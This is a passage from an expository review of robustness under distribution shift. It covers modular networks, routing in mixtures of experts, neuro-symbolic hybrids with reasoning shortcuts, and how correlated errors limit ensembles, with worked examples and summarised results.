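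No amount of data from the two training quadrants could rule this solution out. The right division had removed most of the wrong solutions but not all, so the outcome depended on the random start. Qian and colleagues dropped the best and worst quarter of runs from some of their averages, which is reasonable for showing typical behaviour but hides these failures, which would matter to someone who had to deploy a single trained network.

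### When training has to assign the modules

Qian's team knew in advance which inputs belonged together. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured how much of the benefit remains when training has to work this out. In the simplest of their tasks, each example has two numbers and a label c that selects one of several rules. Each rule is a different weighted sum,

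y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

They compared four systems, all of which receive the numbers and the rule label:

- The monolithic system is one network.
- The ordinary modular system has as many modules as there are rules. Every module computes an answer and a confidence score from the whole input, and the system averages the answers, weighted by the scores.
- A third system is the same, except that the weights depend on the rule label alone, so the two numbers can't distract it.
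- In the pre-assigned system, the label itself selects the module, and each module trains on exactly one rule.

Given enough capacity, each of these systems can compute only a subset of the functions that the previous one can. So if the pre-assigned system does best, that is because its design excludes wrong solutions, as in the tests on the bump, and not because it can compute more functions.

The team trained about 20,000 models with 2 to 32 rules, using three kinds of network. The pre-assigned system performed best in most comparisons, on both familiar and shifted data, and its advantage was largest with many rules. Ordinary modular systems usually outperformed monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, monolithic networks did about as well and sometimes better.

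Mittal and colleagues also measured why the ordinary modular systems fell short. One problem is collapse, in which some modules do little or nothing. With R equally common rules, R modules and p(m) for the share of the work that module m does, their measure for the least used module is

C = 1 − R × (smallest p(m)).

If four modules each do 25% of the work, C is 0. If their shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, C is 0.6, and if one module is idle, C is 1. But equal shares don't guarantee specialisation, because each module could be doing a quarter of the work on every rule. The team also measured how far each system was from having one module per rule. Uneven shares and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew, when a correct division would have helped most. Basing the weights on the rule label alone helped a little.

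These tests favored monolithic networks in one respect, because every training step used fresh examples and built-in structure should matter most when data is scarce. The shift was also fairly simple, with inputs more spread out than in training or sequences of a different length. The study is therefore good evidence that training finds poor divisions, but it provides little evidence about new combinations of familiar parts.

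### Helping a network find its modules

The theoretical case for modules is that they can learn from less data. If ten points are enough to learn a function of one variable, a general function of six variables may need about 10⁶. But if the function is a sum of six one-variable functions, and a separate module handles each variable, the number of points needn't grow with the number of variables. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, derive a result of this kind for a simplified model in which networks are linear in their weights. They assume that each module receives only a low-dimensional part of the input and that the system adds up the modules' outputs.

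Mittal's results showed that ordinary training often misses this advantage, which motivated a method that gives each module a better starting point for training.

1. Pick at random the direction along which the module will read the input.
2. Fit the training answers using only what is visible along that direction, and measure how large the weights of the fit have to be.
3. Adjust the direction to make those weights smaller, and repeat.
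4. Once every module has its direction, train the whole network in the usual way.

The size of the weights can indicate whether a model is fitting the data along the right direction. Suppose the answer depends smoothly on x₁ alone. Two examples with almost the same x₂ can then have very different answers, so a curve fitted against x₂ must be steep to pass through both, and a steep curve requires large weights.

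In the main test, each system had to classify six CIFAR-10 pictures joined into one input. In one version, no combination of six classes in the test set appeared in the training set. In another, the systems were trained on pictures with added noise and tested on clean ones. The table gives the average share of pictures that each system classified correctly.

| Condition | Monolithic | Modular, random start | Modular, special start |
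|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training and test sets | 42.9% | 45.7% | 50.5% |
| Class combinations absent from training | 42.6% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| Moderate noise in the training pictures | 39.5% | 43.1% | 47.0% |
| Strong noise in the training pictures | 31.8% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

The specially initialised network beats the monolithic one by more than 7 points on both the ordinary test set and unseen combinations. All three systems lose less than a point when the combinations are new, and the monolithic network loses the least. The modules therefore improved performance overall but did not reduce the drop on new combinations.

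The comparison between the first two rows is imperfect. There are a million possible combinations of six classes, and the ordinary training set had a million random examples, so about 37% of combinations would also have been missing from it by chance. Correcting for this would still leave losses of roughly a point or less.

The monolithic network probably copes because this test lacks the misleading cue in the example with shapes and colours. The pictures were combined at random, so a cat in the first position gives almost no information about what is in the second. The network also has separate outputs for each of the six pictures, so it never has to classify a combination as a whole. A harder test would pair certain classes in training and separate them in testing.

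With strong noise in the training pictures, the specially initialised network lost 15.8 points, compared with 11.2 for the monolithic network and 11.0 for the ordinary modular one, and its lead over the ordinary modular network disappeared. A plausible reason is that the noise made the right directions harder to find, though the experiment doesn't establish this. The modules also shared one set of weights, because each had the same job of recognising a picture. That is a legitimate use of knowledge about the task, but some of the advantage over the monolithic network may come from sharing weights.

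The ranking of the baselines changed on other tasks. When the networks learned sums of sine waves, the monolithic network needed less data than the ordinary modular one. On a variant in which each module's input was a distance, the average error was 1.30 for the monolithic network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular one and 0.39 for the one with the special start. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that with their method the amount of data needed still grew with the number of inputs, contrary to the theory.

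Qian's team tried a different way of finding modules, inspired by the behaviour of biological neurons. They trained a fully connected network to compute four separate functions of four inputs, and added random noise to each unit's output. The network split into four separate channels when the noise grew with the unit's activity, but not when the noise had a constant size.

The effect comes from hidden cancellations. A network that mixes its inputs might compute f₁(x₁) + x₂ − x₂, which is correct as long as the last two terms cancel exactly. If each copy of x₂ passes through a different noisy unit, the copies no longer cancel, and training can reduce the resulting error by removing the irrelevant input. Constant noise acts like an ordinary penalty on large weights, and mixing inputs doesn't increase that penalty. Qian's team also obtained the separation without noise, by penalising the product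 of each connection's squared weight and the squared activity of the unit that feeds it.

With enough training data, networks trained this way had lower errors than networks trained with an ordinary weight penalty when researchers added noise to the networks' units. This result shows robustness to faulty units, not to unfamiliar inputs.

Finding the channels also required a lot of data. To learn that an output does not depend on x₂, a network needs examples that lie close together and differ in x₂, and likewise for every other input. By the team's estimate, the number of examples grows roughly as D × mᴰ, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of points needed along each. With m = 5, four inputs need about 2,500 examples and eight need about 3 million. A designer who already knows the division could train a network on all the functions at once with about as many examples as one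 function needs.

Modules are appealing because they avoid having to cover an exponential number of combinations, but a flexible network may need an exponential number of examples to discover the modules. The benefit is therefore most reliable when the division into modules comes from a source other than the training data, such as an engineer's knowledge of the task. Qian and colleagues suggest that in animals it comes from evolution.

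### How a mixture of experts routes its input

Mixtures of experts are the modular networks most widely used in practice, and their main advantage in large language models is that they save computation. An expert is usually a small network inside one layer, and a model has many such layers. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which each layer repeats for every token.

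1. The router, a small learned part of the layer, takes the list of numbers that represents the token and gives each expert a score.
2. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the others.
3. A softmax function turns the k scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the power of the score.
4. The k experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, multiplied by the weights.

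For example, suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.9 and −1, and k is 2. The layer uses the first two experts, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Two properties of this arithmetic matter on unfamiliar input. The router always picks k experts, however poorly they all suit the token. If every score in the example dropped by 5, the weights would still be 0.73 and 0.27. A small change in the scores can also swap one expert for another. If the third expert's score rises from 0.9 to 1.1, it replaces the second expert completely, and the layer's output may jump.

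Routing may help under distribution shift when familiar subjects appear in a new combination. For example, the router may be able to send every token in a legal question about a chemical process to a suitable expert, even if no training document combined the two subjects. But if the shift changes the router's scores, the router may send tokens to experts that have hardly trained on anything like them.

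The optimistic view has some support from Li and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that sparse mixtures of experts are naturally good at generalising to new domains. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) summarises the idea: different experts can take on different domains of knowledge, so the model handles a change of domain better than a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every input. This is the same argument as the one about familiar parts, and it too holds only if the experts match the parts and the router recognises those parts in new surroundings.

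### Experts as noise filters

Sun and colleagues propose a different reason why a mixture of experts might be more robust. In their theory, each input activates only one block of features, but noise affects all the blocks. A dense model adds up every block, including the noise from idle ones, while an expert that receives only the active block leaves that noise out. Both models have the same total number of parameters, so the mixture's advantage doesn't come from being larger.

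A small invented example with four features shows the effect. On each input, one feature, chosen at random, carries a signal with a variance of 4, and the others are zero. The task is to output the signal after noise with a variance of 1 affects all four features. The best dense linear model halves every feature and adds them up. Its mean squared error is 2, half from shrinking the signal and half from the noise. A mixture whose router picks the right feature multiplies that feature by 0.8 and has an error of 0.8.

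| Situation | Dense model's error | Mixture's error |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise as in training | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Four times the noise variance, correct routing | 5.00 | 2.72 |
| Same noise as in training, wrong expert | 2.00 | 4.64 |

When the noise gets stronger and the routing stays correct, the mixture's error rises by 1.92 and the dense model's by 3, although the mixture's rises more in proportion because it started lower. If the router picks the wrong feature, the mixture outputs pure noise and misses the whole signal. At the original noise level, the mixture loses its advantage once the router is wrong about 31% of the time.

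Sun and colleagues' theory depends heavily on the router. They prove that a nearly perfect router is achievable when the data have the block structure they assume, but they point out that a dense model may do better when a disturbance causes misrouting. The theory is less sensitive to its requirement that each input use a separate block of features. When they blurred the blocks into one another in a simulation, the mixture's lead in accuracy fell only from 9.7 points to 9.1, although the routing in that simulation was perfect by design.

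Their tests on trained networks gave mixed results. They added strong noise to the internal activations of a small language model and compared how simple mixture-of-experts classifiers and dense classifiers performed on them. On three language tasks, the mixture lost 7.7 to 8.6% of its performance and the dense classifiers lost 9.3 to 12.4%. On a fourth task, sorting news stories by topic, the mixture lost about 7.8% and the dense classifiers lost 3.9 to 6.0%.

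The most striking result comes from ImageNet-C. Under the strongest random noise, a mixture of experts classified 59.7% of images correctly and a larger dense network 46.6%, although they were almost equal on clean images, at 84.8% and 84.3%. The comparison can't separate the effect of the experts from differences in training recipe and image size. The mixture received images of 384 by 384 pixels and the dense network images of 224 by 224, so the mixture had almost three times as many pixels over which to average out the noise.

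In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) controlled these factors much better. Their student project at Uppsala University compared three classifiers that used the same ResNet-18 design to extract features from CIFAR-10 images and differed only in the part that turned those features into a class. One used a single dense network, one averaged the outputs of eight small experts, and one used two of its eight experts for each image. Each system had 11.44 million parameters in total.

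The dense version got 87.9% on validation images, and the sparse version and the version that used all experts both got 88.2%. That 0.3-point gap is about the same as the standard error from random sampling alone on a set of 10,000 images. The sparse version was slower, at about 18,500 images a second against 28,000 for the dense one, because the routing took more time than it saved. The project didn't test shifted images, so we don't know whether the three would degrade equally. The results suggest that a mixture has little built-in advantage in accuracy when the sizes match, at least on a small and uniform dataset with experts only in the final part of the network.

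The students also found a sign of the jumps that routing can cause. When they moved the trained weights along the direction to which the loss was most sensitive, the loss rose more sharply in the mixtures than in the dense network. They attribute this to images switching between experts.

### When the router chooses badly

Teng's team tested misrouting directly on a language model with 746 million parameters, of which about 290 million are active on each token. It has 32 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. They sent each token to experts in the middle of the router's ranking instead of its top-ranked ones.

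The average log loss per token rose from 3.187 to 7.249, so the middle-ranked experts were not usable substitutes. With natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 1 in 24 to about 1 in 1,400.

One cause is that an expert trains mainly on the tokens it receives, so an expert that the router ranks in the middle for some kind of token has trained little on that kind. Teng and colleagues tried to correct this by changing the training objective. At each layer, their method keeps a running estimate of the loss associated with each expert and gives more weight to tokens that pass through the experts with high losses. The router and the architecture stay the same.

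| Measure | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with normal routing | 3.187 | 3.182 |
| Loss with forced misrouting | 7.249 | 7.071 |
| Mean loss on unfamiliar text | 3.151 | 3.157 |
| Gap between best and worst expert on unfamiliar text | 1.018 | 0.947 |

The robust version loses 4.3% less from misrouting, but misrouting still ruins its performance. On 60,000 examples from benchmarks not used in training, the experts became more even in quality, but the mean loss didn't improve. The method raised the average score on seven standard language tasks from 66.3% to 67.7% for a larger model with 10.3 billion parameters. It seems to be a useful training method, but mostly for reasons other than robustness to shift.

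Forced misrouting is much harsher than most real shifts, because it affects every token at once. The result shows how much a mixture depends on its router, but not how often unfamiliar text causes routing errors. The tests also didn't include a dense model, so they can't establish that mixtures degrade faster than dense networks.

A system that can keep learning after a shift can adapt by adding new experts. In *Dynamic Mixture of Experts Against Severe Distribution Shifts*, Kim (2025) trained a program to play Craftax, a game in which each stage has its own look and tasks, and added an expert to each mixture layer halfway through training. When the player moved from the first stage to a dungeon, the router in one layer promptly switched to the new expert. The enlarged network also scored higher than one that had both experts from the start. However, this adaptation depended on further training.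 The router learned where to send the dungeon stage by playing it, and would have had no such basis for routing a stage it had never trained on.

### Why an expert need not be a meaningful module

The word "expert" suggests a specialist in some subject, but the usual training objective doesn't ask for one. The router and the experts learn together to predict the next token, and engineers add a penalty to spread the work evenly. Without it, a few experts tend to receive most of the tokens, which wastes the others and overloads the hardware that runs the busy ones. A common form of the penalty for n experts is

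L = n × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens for which the router selects expert i and Pᵢ is the average weight that it gives that expert. With four experts and one expert per token, L is 1 if all four get equal shares and 4 if one gets everything.

Suppose now that 70% of the training text is English and 10% each is French, German and Russian. With one expert per language, L would be 4 × (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or 2.08. Splitting the English text among several experts and merging the smaller languages would bring L closer to 1. The penalty therefore discourages dividing the text by language, even if that would be the most useful division. It is usually small enough for the main objective to override it, so experts can still specialise, but an even load is not evidence that they have specialised usefully.

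Experts specialise to some degree. In the Uppsala project, most of them dealt mainly with one or two classes of image. But an expert for cats and dogs, like the module that handled all objects in colours 0 to 4, handles a subset of the inputs without separating the parts within each one, such as an animal's shape and its background. If all the cats in its training images were indoors, it may fail on a cat in the snow, just as a monolithic network would.

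In the theory by Boopathy and colleagues, modules need little data because each receives only a small part of the input. But in a standard mixture of experts, every selected expert receives the token's whole representation, so it can pick up any cue that a monolithic network could. Boopathy and colleagues expect routing to bring the same benefit only to the extent that it narrows what each expert has to process.

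## The case for joining learned perception to explicit rules

A modular network learns all its parts from examples, while the designers of a hybrid write some parts, such as addition, as explicit rules. Some hybrids use physical equations instead, but the argument is easiest to follow with arithmetic and logic.

### Rules that apply to every input

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, makes the argument with a simple task. A small neural network receives a four-digit binary number and must copy it. All the training numbers are even (0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100), so they all end in 0. The trained network copies other even numbers, such as 1110, correctly, but when it receives 1111, it typically returns 1110. Adding more layers or units doesn't help.

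The network learned to output 0 in the last place because every correct answer in training ended in 0. It also learned nothing from the last input digit, because that digit was always 0 and standard training changes a connection's weight in proportion to the input it carries.

A programmer would write the identity function as f(x) = x. Marcus calls this an operation over a variable, because x can stand for any number and the program treats every number the same way. Such an operation works for all inputs of a given class, including untried ones, so a long or rare input is no harder than a short or common one. He argues that a network that fits a curve to examples is dependable only near those examples, and mentions a system that learned to add as many as six 1s but failed on seven or more.

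The copying example depends on how the network is built, as Marcus acknowledges. A network that applied the same weights to each digit could learn to copy a 1 from the first three places and would then copy 1111 correctly. But it would succeed because its designer had built in the assumption that all the digits follow one rule, which supports Marcus's point.

He also concedes that operations over variables don't explain learning. Since 1984 the Cyc project has spent thousands of person-years writing common-sense knowledge in logical form, and he considers the results disappointing. He therefore wants hybrids in which networks learn from data and explicit operations handle abstract knowledge, though he thinks even these won't be enough for robust AI.

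Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes the best-known opposing argument, that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus replies that Sutton's examples come from closed domains, such as board games and speech recognition. Another opponent, Yoshua Bengio, expects neural networks to learn something like symbolic computation by themselves. If they did, and their parts corresponded to variables and operations, Marcus would count that as a success for symbols too, which makes this part of his position hard to refute. Much of his evidence comes from small networks and from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that later ones have far surpassed. It is easier to test his narrower claim that a system with an exact rule will cope with longer inputs than a system that learned the task from examples.

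### Trained on three objects, tested on seven

Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, ran such a test on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. They used three tasks:

- Addition: the image shows two rows of handwritten digits, and the answer is the sum of the two numbers.
- XOR: the image shows a row of handwritten 0s and 1s, and the answer is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even.
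- Shapes: the image shows coloured shapes, and the question is whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

The training images had three digits per number, three binary digits or three shapes. The test images had three, five or seven. The rule stayed the same, and every system received it in advance, so none had to infer it. The team compared five approaches, all using the same VLM with 7 billion parameters:

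1. Prompting: the VLM answers directly, after five examples in its prompt.
2. End-to-end tuning: the VLM trains on 10,000 three-object images with their answers, then answers directly.
3. Prism: the VLM lists the objects, and a language model works out the answer from the list.
4. ViperGPT: GPT-4o writes a program for the task, which calls an object detector and the VLM.
5. VLC, the team's own method: the VLM lists the objects, and a circuit of logical operations (AND, OR and NOT) applies the rule exactly.

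The table gives the percentage of correct answers with three, five and seven objects (or digits per number).

| Approach | Addition | XOR | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 27.0 / 7.0 / 1.9 | 71.7 / 49.5 / 50.1 | 65.1 / 62.1 / 66.6 |
| End-to-end tuning | 79.7 / 2.5 / 1.4 | 99.8 / 46.6 / 52.0 | 100.0 / 64.3 / 57.8 |
| Prism | 50.2 / 46.2 / 30.7 | 51.1 / 50.2 / 50.5 | 58.3 / 55.1 / 56.4 |
| ViperGPT | 19.7 / 1.9 / 0.0 | 85.7 / 45.4 / 42.7 | 96.6 / 91.2 / 84.7 |
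| VLC | 54.6 / 57.8 / 52.1 | 97.4 / 72.8 / 60.3 | 96.0 / 90.0 / 92.2 |

End-to-end tuning gave the best results on familiar images in all three tasks, but VLC did better than the tuned model on images with more objects. On addition, the tuned model fell from 79.7% to almost zero, while VLC stayed between 52% and 58%. On XOR, the tuned model fell from 99.8% to about 50%, which is chance. VLC also dropped sharply on XOR, losing 37 points between three and seven digits and ending only 8 points ahead of the tuned model.

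Separating perception from reasoning was not enough by itself. ViperGPT's programs were correct, but its object detector failed to find the individual digits in the addition images. Prism performed at chance on XOR even with three digits. However, the team prompted Prism's language model to output only "True" or "False" with no explanation, so this was a weak test of what a language model can do with a list of digits when it can write out intermediate steps.

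The results for end-to-end tuning also depend on the VLM. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with another VLM, the tuned model got 95.3% and 97.7% on five and seven shapes, almost the same as VLC. On XOR it was still near chance, while VLC got 95.4% and 87.4%. So a single network can sometimes learn a rule that carries over to more objects, though its score on familiar images doesn't show whether it has. The largest VLM in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger systems.

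### How misread symbols affect the answer

VLC's rule for XOR is exact at any length, so its errors must come from reading the digits. A simple calculation shows how such errors build up. Suppose a system reads each of n symbols correctly with probability p, and that misreadings are independent of one another. An addition needs every digit to be right, apart from rare cases in which two errors cancel, so

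P(sum correct) = pⁿ.

XOR is more forgiving, because misreading a binary digit reverses the answer and a second misreading reverses it back. The answer is right whenever the number of misreadings is even, which has probability

P(XOR correct) = ½ [1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ].

This follows from scoring each correct reading +1 and each misreading −1. The product of the scores is +1 if the number of misreadings is even and −1 if it is odd. Each score averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the product of n independent scores averages (2p − 1)ⁿ. Because the product is always +1 or −1, the probability that it is +1 is half of one plus its average, or ½(1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ).

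If p, the chance of reading each digit correctly, is 95%, for example, the sum of two seven-digit numbers (14 digits) is right 49% of the time, and the XOR of seven binary digits is right 74% of the time. As the inputs get longer, accuracy tends towards zero for addition and 50% for XOR, even though both rules are exact.

The formula can be compared with the study's results. Chen and colleagues report a "concept accuracy" for the VLM's reading. They don't define it explicitly, but they state that VLC's accuracy on the task can never be lower than concept accuracy. That holds if concept accuracy is the share of images in which the VLM reads every symbol correctly, in which case p is the nth root of concept accuracy. The third and fourth columns below are illustrative calculations that assume independent errors, and the other figures come from the study.

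| Binary digits | Every digit right | Implied accuracy per digit | XOR accuracy from the formula | XOR accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.1% | 99.0% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 64.5% | 91.6% | 69.9% | 72.8% |
| 7 | 48.8% | 90.2% | 60.9% | 60.3% |

The formula fits well and suggests that the extra digits explain only a small part of the loss. If the VLM had kept reading 99.0% of digits correctly, VLC would have solved about 94% of the seven-digit problems. Instead, the VLM read each digit less accurately when the row was longer, so the change meant to test reasoning was also a distribution shift for perception.

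The addition results do not fit the assumption that the VLM misreads each digit independently. It read all six digits correctly in 54.5% of the images with three-digit numbers, which under that assumption implies 90.4% accuracy per digit. At that rate it would read all 14 digits correctly in only 24% of the images with seven-digit numbers, but the actual figure was 52.1%, possibly because misreadings cluster in certain difficult images. As expected, though, almost any misreading makes the sum wrong, and VLC's accuracy on addition was within 0.2 points of its concept accuracy at every length.

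The shapes task tolerates many more misreadings. As the number of objects rose from three to seven, the share of images with every object identified correctly fell from 91.5% to 62.4%, but VLC's accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 92.2%. If a seven-object image contains a red circle and a blue circle, the answer is "no" whatever the other five objects are, so misreading one of those five doesn't change the answer. How gently a hybrid degrades therefore depends on its rule as well as its perception.

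### Better perception and other kinds of shift

Chen and colleagues then trained the VLM to read symbols, using three-object images with every symbol labelled. VLC's accuracy on XOR rose to 90.5% with five digits and 83.8% with seven. It rose to 97.4% on seven shapes, but only from 52.1% to 53.1% on seven-digit addition. Learning to read symbols mostly carried over to longer inputs, unlike learning to give final answers. The team suggests that the visual features needed for recognition change less between the datasets than those used in reasoning.

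The hybrid had an advantage in this comparison because its training data labeled every symbol, while the tuned single model's gave only the answer. None of the five approaches trained a single model to write out the symbols before answering, which would have used the same labels. Some of VLC's lead after this training may therefore come from the labels rather than the explicit rule.

An exact rule also gives little protection against a change in appearance. When the team rotated every digit in the three-digit addition images by 10 degrees, the tuned single model lost 16 points and VLC, without the extra training in reading, lost 15. The same rotation hardly affected either system on XOR. VLC dropped less when the shapes task used colours absent from the training data, falling from 96.0% to 91.5% while the tuned single model fell from 100.0% to 79.8%.

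VLC is also limited, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because people supplied the rules in symbolic form and each task needs a separate circuit. The team asked a language model with 7 billion parameters to turn verbal descriptions into logical formulas. Its formulas for XOR agreed with the true rule on 80% of possible inputs, but even its valid formulas for addition agreed on fewer than 1%. However, when the team tested ViperGPT, GPT-4o wrote correct programs for all three tasks, so a stronger model may be able to formalise a rule that people can state in a sentence. This doesn't help with tasks for which nobody can state the rule, such as recognising a face.

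Perception was an even greater obstacle in a driving task with realistic traffic rules. The system had to judge which of four actions were safe from 21 features of a dashcam image, such as whether a traffic light was red. After training on labelled features, the VLM got all 21 right in 37.3% of familiar images and 31.9% of shifted ones. VLC still had the highest accuracy of the approaches tested.

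### Reasoning shortcuts

The VLM in VLC either could already recognise digits or learned to from labelled symbols. In many other hybrids, the network that reads the symbols trains only on final answers, because labelling every symbol is expensive. Training then corrects the network only when its symbols lead to a wrong answer, so it can learn a wrong mapping from inputs to symbols that still gives correct answers on the training data. This is called a reasoning shortcut.

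*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two training examples. The first shows a 4 and a 5, with the sum 9, and the second shows a 3 and a 2, with the sum 5. A network that reads all four digits correctly fits both examples. So does one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Given a 2 and a 5, a hybrid that uses the second network outputs 10 instead of 7, even though it adds correctly.

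In this case, two more examples solve the problem. A pair of 5s with the answer 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the first example then forces it to read 4 correctly. A 5 and a 3 with the answer 8 does the same for 3, and therefore for 2.

For some rules, no number of examples is enough to ensure that a hybrid reads its inputs correctly. Suppose a hybrid learns the XOR of two binary digits from answers alone, and its network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The two errors cancel, so every answer is right. If the same hybrid receives three digits, the errors no longer cancel, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, then returns to 100% with four digits. Marcus argues that an exact rule applies to inputs of any length, but here the misread digits make the answer wrong for every input of odd length.

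Other kinds of hybrid have the same ambiguity. Marconato and colleagues compare four families. One calculates the probability of each answer from the probabilities of the symbols, like the digit-adding hybrid described earlier. Another penalises a network when its outputs break the rule, a third replaces true and false with degrees of truth, and a fourth works backwards from the right answer to symbols that would produce it. All four learn from whether the symbols and the answer are consistent with the rule. If different combinations of symbols give the same answer, a network that misreads them can therefore score as perfectly as one that reads them correctly, even with unlimited data.

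Restricting the network that reads the symbols can help, but only if the rule and the training data are suitable. If one network reads each digit separately and the training set contains every pair, its readings of two 7s must add up to 14, so it has to read a 7 as 7. The same holds for every other digit, so the full addition task has no shortcuts for such a network. With XOR, two 0s and two 1s both give 0, so a network that reads each digit separately can still swap 0 and 1 and get every answer right.

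Shortcuts are harmless as long as only the answers matter and the task stays the same. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time. But if engineers reused the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on with pedestrians in the road. Tests of the original car's decisions would not have revealed the fault, so the failure would come without warning.

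### Right answers from wrong symbols

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, found signs of this in commonly used benchmarks. They compared two kinds of hybrid. In the first, a network learns to read symbols by training on final answers, as described above. In the second, a foundation model, a large network already trained on very broad data, is prompted to read the symbols without further training. In both, an explicit program then works out the answer.

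The best trained hybrid was ahead by 11 points on adding five handwritten digits, 25 on evaluating handwritten arithmetic and 31 on identifying plants from photographs of leaves. The best prompted hybrid was ahead by 39 points on working out family relationships from short texts and by 15 on answering questions about pictures of simple objects.

The team then looked at the problems that a trained hybrid got right and a prompted one got wrong. On the three tasks where the trained hybrid's symbols could be checked, every symbol was correct in 0% of these cases for family relationships, 16% for leaves and 14% for the pictures of objects. The trained hybrid's advantage in these cases therefore came largely from wrong symbols that happened to produce right answers. For one family story, the prompted hybrid extracted the correct facts, but the program couldn't derive the answer from them. The trained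 hybrid reached the answer by inventing a father and son.

These percentages don't estimate how often a trained hybrid's symbols are wrong overall, because the team looked only at problems that the other hybrid got wrong. Such problems are more likely to involve unclear images or a faulty program. The figure for leaves also depends on people's judgements of photographs, which often differed. The analysis didn't include an ordinary network without a program, so it can't show whether one would have been more or less robust than the trained hybrid.

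One test of robustness added slight noise to the images. On two of the datasets, the noise lowered the trained hybrids' accuracy by 21 and 11 points, but the prompted hybrids' accuracy by only 6 points on each. Stein and colleagues think the trained networks had overfitted to peculiarities of their small datasets. Both kinds of hybrid use explicit programs, so the difference here comes from the networks that read the symbols.

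### Getting the symbols right

The most direct remedy for reasoning shortcuts is to label the symbols, but the number of labels needed is a practical problem. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) studied a version of the digit-adding task whose training set contains only some of the digit pairs. Four standard hybrids classified only 3% to 13% of digits correctly.

When the researchers labelled every 4 and every 9 but no other symbols, three of the hybrids had F1 scores of at most 0.22. (F1 combines the share of a system's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.) When the researchers also rewarded the use of a wider range of symbols, two of the three scored above 0.9, but the third reached only 0.31.

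Their own method uses prototypes, which are reference points for each symbol:

1. Label one image of each digit.
2. Use a network to turn every image into a point in a space with many dimensions. The point for a labelled image is that digit's prototype.
3. Give an unlabelled image a probability for each digit in proportion to e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the image's point to the digit's prototype.
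4. Train the network so that the resulting digits give the right sums, and keep updating the prototypes as the network changes.

If an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for the digit 3, 3 from the prototype for the digit 8, and very large from all the others, it has an 88% probability of being a 3 and a 12% chance of being an 8. The size of each training adjustment depends on these probabilities as well as on the error in the sum. Training therefore favours digits that resemble the image, rather than any digits that give the right sum.

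With prototypes, the four hybrids read 95% to 98% of digits correctly. With ordinary pretraining on the same labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, they read only 33% to 64% correctly. On a task with coloured shapes, which vary less than handwriting, ordinary pretraining did almost as well as prototypes. The prototypes also needed a label for nearly every symbol in the shapes task. With one symbol left unlabelled, the best hybrid's F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65.

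The gain was much smaller on real driving images. With 126 labelled images, the F1 score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, and it varied between runs by about as much as the score itself. These experiments mainly measure whether a network has learned the right symbols. Learning them should help a hybrid handle new combinations, but the experiments do not directly measure accuracy under shift.

Stein and colleagues recommend using a foundation model to read the symbols, without training it on final answers. VLC works this way in its basic form. Training then can't push the model towards wrong symbols that happen to give the right answer. If the program is faulty, the symbols can still be right when the answer is wrong, which makes the fault easier to find. But the model still misreads some symbols. Before any extra training, the VLM in VLC misread at least one digit in about 46% of images showing two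 three-digit numbers.

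## Whether the members of an ensemble fail on the same inputs

When a hybrid's network misreads some symbols, one remedy is to have several networks read each symbol and vote. The vote helps only if the networks tend to misread different symbols. In any ensemble, extra members help less when their errors are more strongly correlated.

### What correlation costs

Suppose M models each predict a number. Their errors average zero and have variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The sum of the errors then has M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M², so the variance of the average error is

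[Ms² + M(M − 1)rs²] / M² = s²(r + (1 − r)/M).

With independent errors it would be s²/M. The M correlated models are therefore worth as much as

M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

independent ones.

| Error correlation r | Worth of 10 models | Worth of 100 models | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When the correlation between members' errors is r = 0.6, averaging ten models cuts the variance by 36%, which makes the typical error only 20% smaller. Adding ninety more models barely reduces it further.

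As the ambiguity decomposition showed, averaging removes only the part of the error on which the models differ. Here that part has variance (1 − r)s², and the shared part, with variance rs², remains however many models are averaged.

The members' predictions can't reveal a shared error either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for models that score answers. Suppose three thermometers read 24, 25 and 26 degrees. The true temperature could be 25 with no shared error, or 19 with a shared error of 6 degrees. Distinguishing the two cases requires an outside measurement.

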